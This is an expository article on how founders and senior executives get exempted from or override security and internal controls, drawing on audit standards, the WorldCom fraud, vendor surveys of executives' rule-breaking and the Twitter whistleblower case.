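# Whether founders and senior executives are exempt from security controls in practice

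## Security controls and the ways a leader can be exempt

A security control is a rule or mechanism that limits, checks or records what a person can do with an organisation's systems, data or premises. Examples include door badges and bans on sending work files to private email addresses. Organisations mostly write such rules for everybody, but leaders hire and promote the staff who enforce them, and a founder may have set up the computer systems personally. It is therefore unclear how far the rules constrain leaders in practice.

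Suppose a chief executive asks for a copy of the company's most valuable file. It might be a customer database or a drug formula. At a company that develops AI, it would be the model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Companies with identical written policies could handle this request differently. At one, the system blocks the copy until a second person approves. At another, the copy goes through, and a record of it goes to someone whose job is to ask the reason for it. At a third, an engineer sends the file within minutes and nobody else ever hears about it.

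### What controls do

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sorts controls by timing in *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the 2025 edition of its rulebook for federal managers. A preventive control keeps an unwanted event from happening, and a detective control finds the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. For example, a lock on the server room is preventive, and a nightly list of unusually large downloads is detective. GAO points out that the value of detection depends on how promptly someone corrects the problem. This is a serious limitation for valuable files, because nobody can undo the copying once a file has left the building, whereas a finance department can often recover a mistaken payment.

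Organisations also punish people who break security rules. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a formal sanctions process as a security control. An employee who keeps sharing a password might get a warning and then lose access, and the organisation must tell designated officials who was sanctioned and why. The catalogue includes minimum requirements for US federal systems but is voluntary for private companies.

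Much depends on who has privileged access, meaning rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as reading live customer data or changing a system's settings. NIST's glossary entry for *privileged user* lists "root user" and "superuser" as synonyms and defines the term as someone authorised "and therefore, trusted" to do what ordinary users cannot. NIST's catalogue also includes the principle of least privilege, under which people should have only the access their assigned tasks require. Taken literally, this would give a chief executive little access, because running a company involves many decisions about the customer database but hardly ever requires a raw copy of it.

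An audit log records who did what on a system and when, for instance that a particular account copied a file at 2:14 on a Sunday morning. NIST lists keeping the log and reviewing it as separate controls. The organisation must set how often someone reviews the records and who receives the findings.

Segregation of duties means splitting a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. For example, the employee who approves payments should not also hold the chequebook and keep the accounts. NIST says the staff who grant access to computer systems should not also run the audit functions. Two-person authorization is narrower. It requires a second person to approve a particular action, such as deleting the backups, before it goes ahead. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation is less effective against a chief executive, since each new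 approver may still be a subordinate.

### Five forms of exemption

A *written exemption* is a standing rule or setting that leaves a named person, role or account out of a control. For example, a company might cap downloads on every laptop except those on a list labelled "executives". Even strict designs allow such exemptions. Under mandatory access control, a user who may read a file still cannot pass it on or change the rules that govern it. NIST's specification nevertheless lets an organisation free chosen users from some or all of those limits. NIST intends these users to have only the privileges they need, but the organisation decides who they are. Written exemptions are easy to find for anyone with permission to read the settings.

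An *exception* is a one-off permission to skip a control, granted on request. In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US federal networks, had permission to use the public version of ChatGPT, which CISA blocks by default. Politico reported in January 2026 that he had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only". Accounts differ on whether other employees had access. SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT* says they did not, while MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* describes a temporary exception for some employees. The difference matters because an exception that only the director can get is a privilege of rank, not ordinary administration open to anyone with a good reason. Senator Grassley (2026)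 asked Gottumukkala for the actual scope of a use that CISA had called "short-term and limited", and for the records behind the approval. If the exception was properly run, those records would include a reason, an approver and an end date.

In *management override*, a manager uses authority, without needing permission, to get round a control that works for everyone else, typically by telling a subordinate to set it aside. The authority can be informal. *Management Override* (2026), a short warning to local governments from the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, covers elected officials and department heads, but also anyone with a strong personality or with "too many important things to do" to follow procedure. The Office of the Inspector General (2025) at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, formally found that senior management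 had overridden established IT security practice in rolling out a government-wide email system, and had reintroduced significant security risks to the agency.

With *non-enforcement*, nobody orders an exemption. The control covers the leader on paper, but no one applies it or punishes the breach. Imagine a company that locks the account of anyone who skips the yearly security training. The founder skips it three years running, and the administrator leaves the founder's account unlocked without ever discussing it with anyone. This is probably the hardest form to document, since there is no instruction or request to find. The Minnesota auditor's advice applies directly here: the governing body should make clear that the rules apply to every official, and employees should be able to report irregularities without fear of retaliation.

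The remaining form of exemption is *holding the mechanism itself*. A root credential is the key or account with full power over a system, including its other accounts. A person who holds one can switch a control off or create a new account that the control does not cover. Power over the audit log is nearly as useful. NIST warns that privileged users who are under audit may inhibit the auditing or alter the records. Its countermeasures include storing the log on a separate machine and requiring two people to approve any deletion.

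This last kind of power depends more on technical role than on rank. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's telecommunications department, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. A chief executive hired from outside may hold no significant credentials and would have to go through an engineer to get the file, while a founder who opened the company's first cloud account may be able to get it without help.

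A control that is missing for everyone is different from these exemptions. Government Executive (2023) reported that inspectors at the US Interior Department cracked 18,174 of 85,944 active passwords (21%), including those for 362 accounts of senior government employees and 288 accounts with elevated privileges. The department had also not fully implemented multifactor login. None of this shows a privilege of rank, which would require comparing the share of senior staff's passwords that were cracked with the 21% for the whole department. Still, a leader in an organisation like this is as unchecked as one with a written exemption, which leaves files just as exposed. The remedy is different because adding a missing control does not require anyone to confront the boss.

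### Whether the leader can, whether anyone would know, whether anyone would act

Arguments about powerful people and security tend to conflate whether a leader can bypass a control, whether anyone would know, and whether anyone would act. A chief executive may be able to copy a file but be certain of getting caught, or the whole security team may see the copying and say nothing.

In the CISA affair, Gottumukkala had an exception that let him use ChatGPT, but he was not exempt from monitoring. His uploads set off internal security alerts and a review at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, according to four officials cited in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. It counts in the monitoring's favour that it covered the agency's own head, but it is less clear what anyone did about the uploads. They dated from the summer of 2025,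 and the press made them public the following January. In February Grassley was still asking what the review had found and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, to remove the documents.

For a company to know what a leader has done, someone must read the logs and be willing to raise what they contain. Acting on that information takes someone with authority over the leader, and the usual procedures usually do not involve such a person. One of NIST's controls is to disable, within a set time, the accounts of people who pose a significant risk. NIST calls for close coordination on this among system administrators, lawyers, human resources managers and the officials who authorise access. At most companies, all of these people ultimately report to the chief executive. If an alert reaches only them, someone will know about the problem, but it is quite uncertain whether anyone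 will act. A board of directors or an outside regulator does not report to the chief executive, but can act only if the alert reaches it.

### Legitimate reasons for special treatment

Some special treatment is sensible. Sequence Inc.'s *Overriding Internal Controls (With Permission?)* (2026), a fraud examiner's blog post, argues that a blanket ban on overrides would be silly because not everything in business is routine. Emergencies are the clearest case. NIST provides for an override of access controls when an event threatens human life or the organisation's ability to carry out its critical work. The organisation has to define the conditions and permitted roles in advance, and the system has to record the use. Security engineers call this break-glass access, after the fire alarm.

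Exemptions are harder to judge when the chief executive has lawful authority over the decision. A chief executive may be entitled to decide that the company will sell its customer database or license its formula, and an engineer who refuses to help could be in the wrong. One argument is that the controls belong to the company and the chief executive speaks for it, so there is nothing to override, but the controls also protect shareholders and customers, sometimes from the chief executive. Authority to decide that a file should go to a business partner also does not create a need to copy it alone and without a record. Two administrators can carry out the decision with the log running, which might take an extra hour.

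Leaders are also prime targets for attackers, which can justify stricter controls for them, such as a hardware login key or a separate phone for travel. Some protective measures also reduce oversight. For example, blocking junior IT staff from the chief executive's mailbox helps keep its contents secret, but leaves fewer people who might notice misuse.

### The limits of case evidence

Known cases over-represent failures of security controls. When a chief executive asks for a restricted file, is refused and drops the matter, nobody has a reason to sue or call a reporter. If the executive never asks, there is no refusal to report. Cases in which a control held occasionally become public, usually because the leader retaliated or something else went wrong later, and they deserve more weight than their small number suggests.

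Known cases are also biased in the other direction, because people who commit fraud try to conceal it, which GAO observes can make it difficult to detect. Pistillo and colleagues note that some insiders have hidden their actions for decades, citing Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence to a foreign state. A leader with power over the log is better placed than most to hide their actions. Nobody can therefore work out from the known cases how often leaders escape controls, or even whether a guess would be too high or too low. A single well-documented case can still prove that a given arrangement is possible, and sometimes identify the control that would have stopped it.

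The strength of the evidence also varies between cases. Inspectors general publish reports on government agencies, so official findings about agencies are fairly common. Cases at private companies come to light mainly through lawsuits, whistleblowers and bankruptcies, where much of the material is one side's allegation. The OPM inspectors' conclusion is an official finding, made after months of audit work. The account of Gottumukkala's uploads rests largely on unnamed officials, although CISA confirmed the exception, and Grassley's first question to him was whether the allegations were accurate.

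## What auditors have learned about managers overriding controls

Accountants treat management override as a weakness that no set of controls can remove. The best-known statement of this view is in *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), a guide to designing and judging a company's controls that replaced a 1992 version. Its publisher is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, which is sponsored by five US accounting and finance associations. The framework lists the "ability of management to override internal control" among the limitations of internal control, along with human error and collusion. COSO concludes that even an effective system can fail and provides only "reasonable assurance".

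Managers can override controls because they run them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, makes managers responsible for designing and operating controls against fraud, but the same managers can direct employees to take part in a fraud or ask for their help. If a company requires two signatures on every large payment, for example, the finance chief can tell both signatories to sign, and the form will look just like a properly approved one. An auditor who checks only for the signatures will conclude that the control works.

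The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards that auditors in many other countries follow, also distinguishes between managers and employees. It warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers, partly because managers can override controls that would stop an employee.

In a small company, requiring the founder to approve everything can make up for weak controls and reduce fraud by employees, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025). But a founder with that much power can also override controls more easily. In some small companies the owner is the only manager and nobody else has a governance role, so there is no oversight separate from management.

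### Tests that do not depend on trust

The IAASB's revised ISA 240, which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk in every audit. They must carry out a fixed set of tests, even if managers seem honest and the risk seems low. Auditors must also presume that a company might misstate its revenue, but they can drop that presumption in simple cases, such as a landlord with one property and one tenant. There is no such exception for override, because managers can do it in unpredictable ways. The PCAOB tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

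Much of the required work concerns journal entries, the records that move amounts between a company's accounts. Most are routine and go through the company's normal checks, so auditors look for unusual ones. The PCAOB's warning signs include round numbers, seldom-used accounts, entries by people who do not normally make them, and late entries with little explanation. Auditors must test specific entries even when the company's controls over them are working, and must ask the staff involved about unusual activity. The IAASB also requires auditors to obtain evidence that their list of entries is complete, because they cannot select an entry for testing if a manager has kept it off the list.

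Some auditors neglect these steps. Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a law firm's blog post, reports that PCAOB staff described common failings in January 2025. Some auditors had not checked that the list of journal entries was complete, and some had tested none of the entries that met their own criteria for possible fraud.

Accounts also contain estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. A manager can skew an estimate without inventing a transaction. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to compare the previous year's estimates with what actually happened. If the errors suggest bias, the auditor must consider whether managers are adjusting the figures to reach an earnings target.

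Auditors have to work out why a company entered into any significant transaction outside the normal course of business. They read the contracts and check that the company approved the deal under its own policies. Warning signs include an overly complex structure, a counterparty with undisclosed ties to the company, and a counterparty that could not afford its side of the deal without help.

All of these tests can fail. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and it accepts that several people telling the same false story can mislead an auditor who has done everything properly. The IAASB considers interviews with managers useful for learning about fraud by employees, but unlikely to reveal much about fraud by the managers themselves. It suggests also questioning people such as in-house lawyers and the staff who record unusual transactions. Auditors must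 also vary their tests, because insiders who know the usual ones can hide things more easily.

Auditors' findings have to reach someone who can overrule the managers. At a large company this is usually the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee its financial reporting. *Management override of internal controls: the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention* (2005), a pamphlet on these committees from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), discusses whistleblowing. A committee that hears only from managers will probably not hear about override. The PCAOB requires auditors to report fraud involving senior management directly to the audit committee, and in some circumstances they must also inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A committee may still be too close to the managers to act on what it hears. The IAASB notes that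 directors' objectivity depends partly on their independence from management.

### WorldCom

WorldCom, a US telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002, is a standard example of a finance chief overriding controls. The large fees it paid other carriers to use their networks were ordinary running costs and should have reduced profit immediately. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had his subordinates record part of these fees as long-term assets, which pushed the cost into later years and inflated profit. He passed his instructions through the controller, David Myers, to mid-level accountants, who made the entries without the required supporting documents. WorldCom disclosed the scheme in June 2002 and put the amount at about $3.8 billion over five quarters. Later reviews, which also covered other manipulations, raised the total to about $11 billion.

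WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries, which the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. Cynthia Cooper, who led the internal auditors, reported to Sullivan. Her team was reviewing capital spending when it came across amounts that nobody could properly explain, and it traced them through the accounting system. When Sullivan asked her to postpone the review, she went to the chair of the audit committee, and within two weeks the board had dismissed Sullivan. He and Myers pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and in 2005 a jury convicted the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers.

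Several people in the accounting department had known about the entries for more than a year, but nothing changed because they all worked for Sullivan. That changed when a director who didn't report to him learned of the entries. Sullivan's method also depended on his staff cooperating every quarter, which made it more fragile than an exemption built into software, such as the one the cryptocurrency exchange FTX coded for its founder's trading firm.

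### How often the people at the top are responsible

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, runs the largest regular survey of workplace fraud. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, each investigator described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them. The table shows the results by the fraudster's position, leaving out the 2% of cases classed as "other".

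| Position | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Employer fired the fraudster | No internal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

The last two columns come close to measuring non-enforcement, and they suggest that it is more common among owners and executives. They should be read with caution because the survey combines owners, who can hardly fire themselves, with hired executives, whom a board can choose not to punish. The larger losses are also ambiguous, since executives may steal more because controls do not stop them or simply because they handle larger sums.

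Investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of all cases, compared with 33% for a lack of controls. The share for override did not rise with seniority. It was 19% or 20% for employees, managers and executives alike, which suggests that override does not come mainly from rank.

This is weaker evidence against management override than it looks. ACFE's category includes frauds by junior staff who got round a control without any authority to set it aside. Investigators also had to choose one main weakness. In frauds by owners and executives, 20% chose "poor tone at the top", which was not in the top three for the other groups. That answer probably includes some cases where a boss had made clear that the rules did not matter. The survey therefore cannot show how many frauds involved a manager using authority to defeat a control.

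Senior executives are implicated in most frauds that falsify a company's published accounts. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), which COSO commissioned, examined 347 companies that the SEC had accused of such fraud in enforcement releases between 1998 and 2007. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases and the chief financial officer in 65%. It named at least one of the two in 89%, up from 83% in an earlier study covering 1987 to 1997.

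These are allegations of "some level of involvement". Within two years of the end of the SEC's investigation, prosecutors had indicted about 20% of the chief executives and finance chiefs, and courts had convicted just over 10%. The sample also contains only cases that the SEC discovered and chose to pursue, and it may have been more inclined to pursue those that involved a chief executive.

The gap between 16% and 89% mostly reflects what each study counted. ACFE's cases are largely thefts, which people at any level can commit, and only 6% involved false financial statements. Publishing false accounts usually requires someone who controls the accounts. In ACFE's data, 20% of the cases in executive and upper management involved financial statement fraud, compared with 2% to 9% in the other departments that it analysed in detail. This suggests that in security, the proportion of offenders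 who are senior depends heavily on who can reach the asset. If only a few senior people could copy a company's most valuable file, they would account for most of the insiders who copied it, however honest executives are in general.

Neither study gives the share of executives who override controls, since both begin with known frauds.

### From ledgers to files

A chief executive can tell an engineer to skip an approval, just as Sullivan told his accountants to move an expense. But auditors have an advantage over security teams, because accounting fraud leaves traces in the accounts.

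Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, so Sullivan could not just delete the network fees. He had to record them somewhere, and they stayed in the asset accounts until Cooper's team found them. Because the books balanced throughout, double entry did not expose the fraud by itself, but it did leave evidence in the accounts.

The PCAOB suggests surprise counts of cash and inventory. A surprise count can reveal a missing laptop, but it can't reveal that files were stolen by copying, because the originals are still in place. The only trace of the copying inside the company may be a line in an audit log, which a privileged user may be able to alter. The auditor's demand for a complete list of journal entries is therefore even more important in security, and it is a good reason to keep the log on a machine that the leader does not control.

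An ordinary financial audit would probably not fill this gap. Auditors examine fraud because it can make the financial statements wrong, and the PCAOB's standard covers theft only where it has that effect. Copying a customer database changes no figure in the accounts, so a clean audit opinion is hardly evidence that nobody took the data. The IAASB's examples of controls against fraud do include limits on powerful users' access, reviews of system logs and measures to stop confidential information leaving "without authority or detection", but an outside auditor would still need a separate assignment to check who can reach an AI company's model weights.

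Fraud investigators also rely heavily on tips, which exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey. More than half of the tips came from employees. External audits exposed far fewer frauds. They were the first to detect 4% of the cases in the Middle East and North Africa, and none in Asia-Pacific or Latin America, although many of these thefts were probably too small to matter to an outside auditor. Falsifying accounts tends to create witnesses, since someone has to make the entries and someone may have to invent the paperwork. A chief executive who needs an engineer's help to copy a file also creates a witness, but a founder with a root credential may be able to copy it alone.

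However, people who help commit a fraud do not always report it. In 49% of ACFE's cases, two or more people had committed the fraud together. Some accomplices were suppliers or customers, but other employees were the most common. Collusion is a further problem for two-person authorization when the approver is a subordinate.

Another difference is that accounting has rules about what a correct entry looks like. Under them, WorldCom's network fees were a running cost regardless of how Sullivan recorded them. But the log entry for a copied file might look the same whether the chief executive was preparing a legitimate deal with a partner or taking the file to a new company. A reviewer would have to ask why the file was copied and check the answer with somebody else, much as auditors do with unusual transactions.

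Stolen money is easier to recover than a copied secret, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. Organisations in the ACFE survey recovered nothing in 56% of cases and everything in only 15%. Finding a fraud late can still stop it from continuing, whereas someone stealing a file may need to copy it only once.

The fixed set of tests seems to be the easiest auditing practice to borrow. A security team could review the chief executive's downloads every month, just as auditors test journal entries at companies they have no reason to suspect. Nobody would have to accuse the chief executive of anything in order to look. The reviewer would need to be outside the chief executive's control and able to report directly to the board, or the chief executive could override the review too.

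## Survey evidence on executives and security rules

Researchers can use surveys to ask executives directly whether they avoid security rules, unlike in studies of known frauds. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell security products, and their best-known figures are about executives asking for exemptions.

### Requests to bypass controls

In Ivanti's *Executive Security Spotlight* (2023), 49% of top executives said they had asked to bypass at least one security measure in the past year. Ivanti, which sells software for managing and securing work devices, surveyed more than 6,500 people in nine countries in the last quarter of 2022, but only 454 were executives. The rest were 5,202 office workers and 902 security professionals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Execs Request Security Bypass Over Past Year* puts the 49% next to the total of 6,500, which makes the figure look better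 supported than it is.

An earlier survey by MobileIron, a mobile security company that Ivanti later bought, gave a higher figure, 76%. *Who is putting security at risk?*, a blog post by the software company Mobile Helix, dates the interviews to February and March 2020. The sample included 300 IT decision makers but only 50 executives, so the 76% is 38 people. Of those 38, 47% had asked for network access for an unsupported device, 45% (about 17 people) had asked to skip multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 37% had asked for access to business data on an unsupported app. Even if the 50 executives were a random sample, the margin of error on the 76% would be about 12 percentage points either way.

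Both companies counted requests, but press accounts often report these as successful bypasses. Bitdefender's *Executives Bypass Security Protocols*, for example, describes MobileIron's 76% as executives who "admitted to bypassing" their organisations' protocols. A request can end in a refusal, a properly reviewed exception or something closer to management override, and neither company reports how many requests succeeded. Both figures also leave out founders who can change the settings themselves and so don't need to ask.

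### Comparisons with other employees

Neither Ivanti nor MobileIron says how many ordinary employees had made the same kind of request, so their figures can't show that executives are unusual. CyberArk, which sells software for controlling access to accounts, had the polling firm Censuswide survey 14,003 employees in six countries in October 2024. It reports that 65% often bypass security policies to make their lives easier, for instance by forwarding work emails to personal accounts. That figure can't be compared with Ivanti's 49% or MobileIron's 76% for executives, because CyberArk asked about breaking rules and the other two asked about seeking permission.

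Another widely quoted figure is the 75% of chief executives in Code42's *Three Quarters of CEOs Admit to Using Unapproved Programs and Applications*. Code42, which sells data backup and recovery software, conducted the survey in March 2017. The figure is less alarming when compared with an earlier survey of large companies, described in Out-Law's *Some businesses unprepared for 'shadow IT' use, according to survey*, which found that 81% of business staff and 83% of IT staff had used at least one online application that their employer had not approved.

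Code42, however, did ask a comparison group the same question. Of the 404 business decision makers in its survey, 52% used unapproved programs. At least 34% of the 404 were chief executives. If the 52% figure includes them, as seems likely, the rate among the other managers was about 40% or lower, and the gap between them and chief executives was wider than the published one.

A few other sponsors have published survey answers by rank. *Study Finds Majority of CEOs Create Data Risks for Their Employers* (2018), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, summarizes a later Code42 survey of nearly 1,700 security, IT and business leaders. More recent surveys mostly concern "shadow AI", meaning AI tools the employer has not approved. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* covers a March 2026 Censuswide survey of 2,001 UK and US employees. The news site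 Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed US adults in August 2025, according to MarketingProfs, and TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* gives the results by rank.

| Survey | Behaviour | Senior group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti, 2022 | Opened files not needed for their role | 34% of executives | 12% of office workers |
| Ivanti, 2022 | Kept the original password for work applications | 24% of executives | 14% of frontline office workers |
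| Code42, 2017 | Used unapproved programs | 75% of chief executives | 52% of business decision makers |
| Code42, 2018, in Winston & Strawn | Kept copies of work on personal devices | 93% of chief executives | 79% of business leaders |
| Cybernews, 2025, in TechRadar | Used unapproved AI tools | 93% of executives and senior managers | 62% of professionals |
| TrustedTech, 2026 | Used unapproved AI tools | 65% of decision-makers | 31% of employees below that level |

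The senior group has the higher figure in every row, which is the best survey evidence that rank makes a difference. The size of the difference is much less certain, because the ratios range from about 1.2 to 2.7.

The first row is the closest to measuring who can reach valuable files, but it is hard to interpret. Ivanti calls this access "unauthorized", yet the note under its chart describes the files only as not needed for the person's role. A chief executive may well have permission to open the payroll file without needing to. Some people opened such files by accident, or because somebody had shared the file by mistake. Executives can usually open more files, so they have more chances to open the wrong one.

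Ivanti also reports inconsistent figures. It says on one page that 45% of leaders let family and friends use their work devices at least monthly, and on another that 27% do. It describes executives as three times as likely as other workers to share devices, but the 27% is four and a half times the 6% it gives for office workers. Its ratio for sharing a work password with an outsider is three, four or five, depending on the page. The direction of these results is probably right, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

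UpGuard (2025), another security company, announced that senior leaders were 50% more likely to use shadow AI. It had surveyed 1,020 UK and US employees that summer, along with a separate group of 542 security leaders. The 50% refers to regular use, according to iStart's *Shadow AI*. Channel Dive reports that overall use was highest among mid-level managers and low-level employees, so the same data could have supported a headline about junior staff.

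Rank is also hard to separate from the kind of work people do. TrustedTech found that 73% of C-suite executives used unapproved AI, but Lagonsin (2026), in *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI*, reports the same 73% for IT and telecoms staff in that survey. TrustedTech says use rises "almost perfectly" with seniority, yet its figure is higher for entry-level employees (36%) than for everyone below decision-maker level (31%). Some people may not know they are breaking a rule. According to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, about 14% of the employees used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them.

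### Who sponsors the surveys, and who answers them

TrustedTech sells Microsoft licences. Its main advice to employers is to make approved tools such as Microsoft Copilot more attractive, and it offers an assessment to help them do so. Its numbers may still be accurate, but sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. Journalists then tend to make the results sound stronger. TechRadar's *Could your CEO be the weakest link* says the executives TrustedTech surveyed "often bypass security protocols", although the behaviour was using an unapproved AI tool.

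Some of the respondents counted as executives may not be executives. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) found that some people misdescribe themselves to qualify for online studies, and that impostors can make up a large proportion of the responses when researchers want a rare group. If 10 of the 1,000 people on an online panel are chief executives, and 2% of the other 990 falsely claim to be, the survey will contain about 20 false chief executives and 10 real ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in the security surveys, but the press releases don't describe any checks on job titles.

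For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method to survey executives about AI at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, mostly with the help of central banks. In the US and UK panels, staff first phoned the executives to confirm their position and company, and did not pay them for answering. Across all four countries, 28% of respondents did not use AI in a typical working week.

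Cybernews, by contrast, claims that 93% of executives and senior managers use AI tools their employer has not approved. The groups differ, and Cybernews would count someone who tries an unapproved tool twice a year but does not use AI in a typical week, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 93%. Yotzov and colleagues also found that US executives used AI for about 1.7 hours a week and US employees for about 1.8. So if executives do use unapproved tools more often than employees, it is probably not because they use AI more in general.

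Even a genuine executive may not answer truthfully. People usually under-report their own rule-breaking, though an executive might exaggerate a little to complain about the IT department. If the two ranks differ in how candid they are, that could explain part of the gap between their answers.

### Academic research on rank and compliance

Academic studies would avoid the sponsors' commercial interest, but most are about other questions. Aurigemma and Mattson (2017), in *Privilege or procedure*, pointed out that research on why employees follow security policies did not account for employees' rank. *A Novel Approach to the Behavioral Aspects of Cybersecurity* (2023), a review, still listed job position among the characteristics needing more study.

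The existing research is more about what motivates people to comply. Balozian, Leidner and Warkentin (2019), in *Managers’ and employees’ differing responses to security approaches*, suggest that a say in writing the policy may do more to persuade lower-level employees, while senior managers respond better when compliance seems meaningful. The 2023 review describes a study of the "psychological contract", the unwritten expectations that an employer and employee have of each other. Whether the employer met these expectations affected managers' compliance more than their subordinates'. These results could help someone write a policy that executives will accept, but they don't measure how often executives break existing policies.

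### The reasons executives give

Of the 50 executives MobileIron surveyed, 68% said security compromised their personal privacy, 62% said it limited what they could do with their devices, and 58% found it too complex to understand. These percentages include executives who had never requested a bypass, so they reflect general grievances more than reasons for particular requests. Privacy is a fair concern when an employer manages a phone that also holds family messages, but it is a much weaker reason for getting round a control on company files.

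The chief executives Code42 surveyed mostly cited productivity. In a November 2025 survey of 2,000 employees for the security company BlackFog (2026), 69% of presidents and C-level executives said that speed trumps privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. CIO Dive reports that more than two-thirds of C-suite executives in a survey for the software company Nitro had used unapproved AI tools in the previous three months. Nitro's chief executive, Cormac Whelan, defended them, arguing that a company that waits for approved tools loses ground to its competitors every day.

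Decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey most often gave practical reasons for using unapproved AI tools, with 29% citing limited access to approved tools and 28% saying the unapproved ones were more efficient. But 24% worried that their organisation would see how often they used AI and that this could harm their careers. This motive is more troubling for security because these people chose an unapproved tool partly to keep their AI use out of their employer's records.

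Survey evidence also suggests that many leaders do not feel immune. Of TrustedTech's decision-makers, 42% believed that their employer monitored their use of AI, compared with 23% of junior staff. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, reports on a survey of over 1,000 US workers by the software company WalkMe, in which C-suite leaders were the most worried about getting caught. Yet 37% of TrustedTech's decision-makers said they would keep using AI tools despite a ban and the threat of discipline, compared with 19% of junior staff. If these answers are honest, leaders are more likely than their staff to expect detection and less likely to be deterred by it. They may doubt that anyone would punish them, but the question was hypothetical, and some who said they would defy a ban might not do so.

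### What security staff say about refusing

In MobileIron's survey, 74% of IT decision makers named the C-suite as the group most likely to ask for relaxed mobile security. They were giving their impressions, and may have named executives partly because a chief executive's request is easier to remember than a sales assistant's.

Ivanti suggests that security staff give in because they are uncomfortable refusing a boss who approves their budget and can fire them. It adds that a favour granted "just this once" makes the next one harder to refuse, and that exhausted staff have little energy to argue. These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly Ivanti's commentary, and the report contains no survey results on how often staff gave in or why. When Ivanti asked leaders and security professionals about barriers to good security, only 21% chose a lack of executive support, compared with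 37% who chose the complexity of their technology.

Security leaders also break the rules. UpGuard found that about 90% of them used unapproved AI tools, compared with roughly 80% of employees. In BlackFog's survey, 21% of respondents believed that their employer would "turn a blind eye" to unapproved AI as long as the work was finished on time. Where that is true, lax enforcement extends beyond executives.

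None of these sponsors reports how many executive requests security staff refused, or whether staff refused other employees' requests more often. Many companies could find out from their help-desk tickets. Ivanti already recommends sampling those tickets for exchanges that embarrassed or alienated an executive.

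## Twitter: the Zatko complaint and Musk's access order

Twitter, the social network that Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, is one of the few companies where outsiders can see how security staff handled requests from senior executives. Its former head of security filed a complaint with US regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later took sworn testimony from former employees. The record includes a finance chief's request in 2021 and an order from Musk in 2022, both of which staff resisted.

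### The FTC's order and Zatko's complaint

Twitter's security has been subject to an FTC consent order, a legally enforceable settlement, since March 2011. The FTC had accused the company of giving far too many employees administrative control over its systems between 2006 and 2009, so that an attacker who hijacked one employee's account could easily compromise the whole service. The order required Twitter to run a security programme to protect users' private information and was due to last until 2031.

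In July 2020 a 17-year-old and his friends phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be IT support and asked for their passwords. A few did as asked, and the group took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Musk and others. Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time. Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, responded by recruiting Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge" and had worked at Google and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Zatko started in November 2020 and took charge of information security, privacy, physical security and internal IT.

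Parag Agrawal, who had been chief technology officer for over four years, replaced Dorsey as chief executive in November 2021 and dismissed Zatko on 19 January 2022, after 14 months in the job. That July, Zatko's lawyers sent the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department a complaint, Whistleblower Aid's *Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022). The complaint accuses Twitter of breaking the 2011 order for years and of misleading its users, its investors and its own board.

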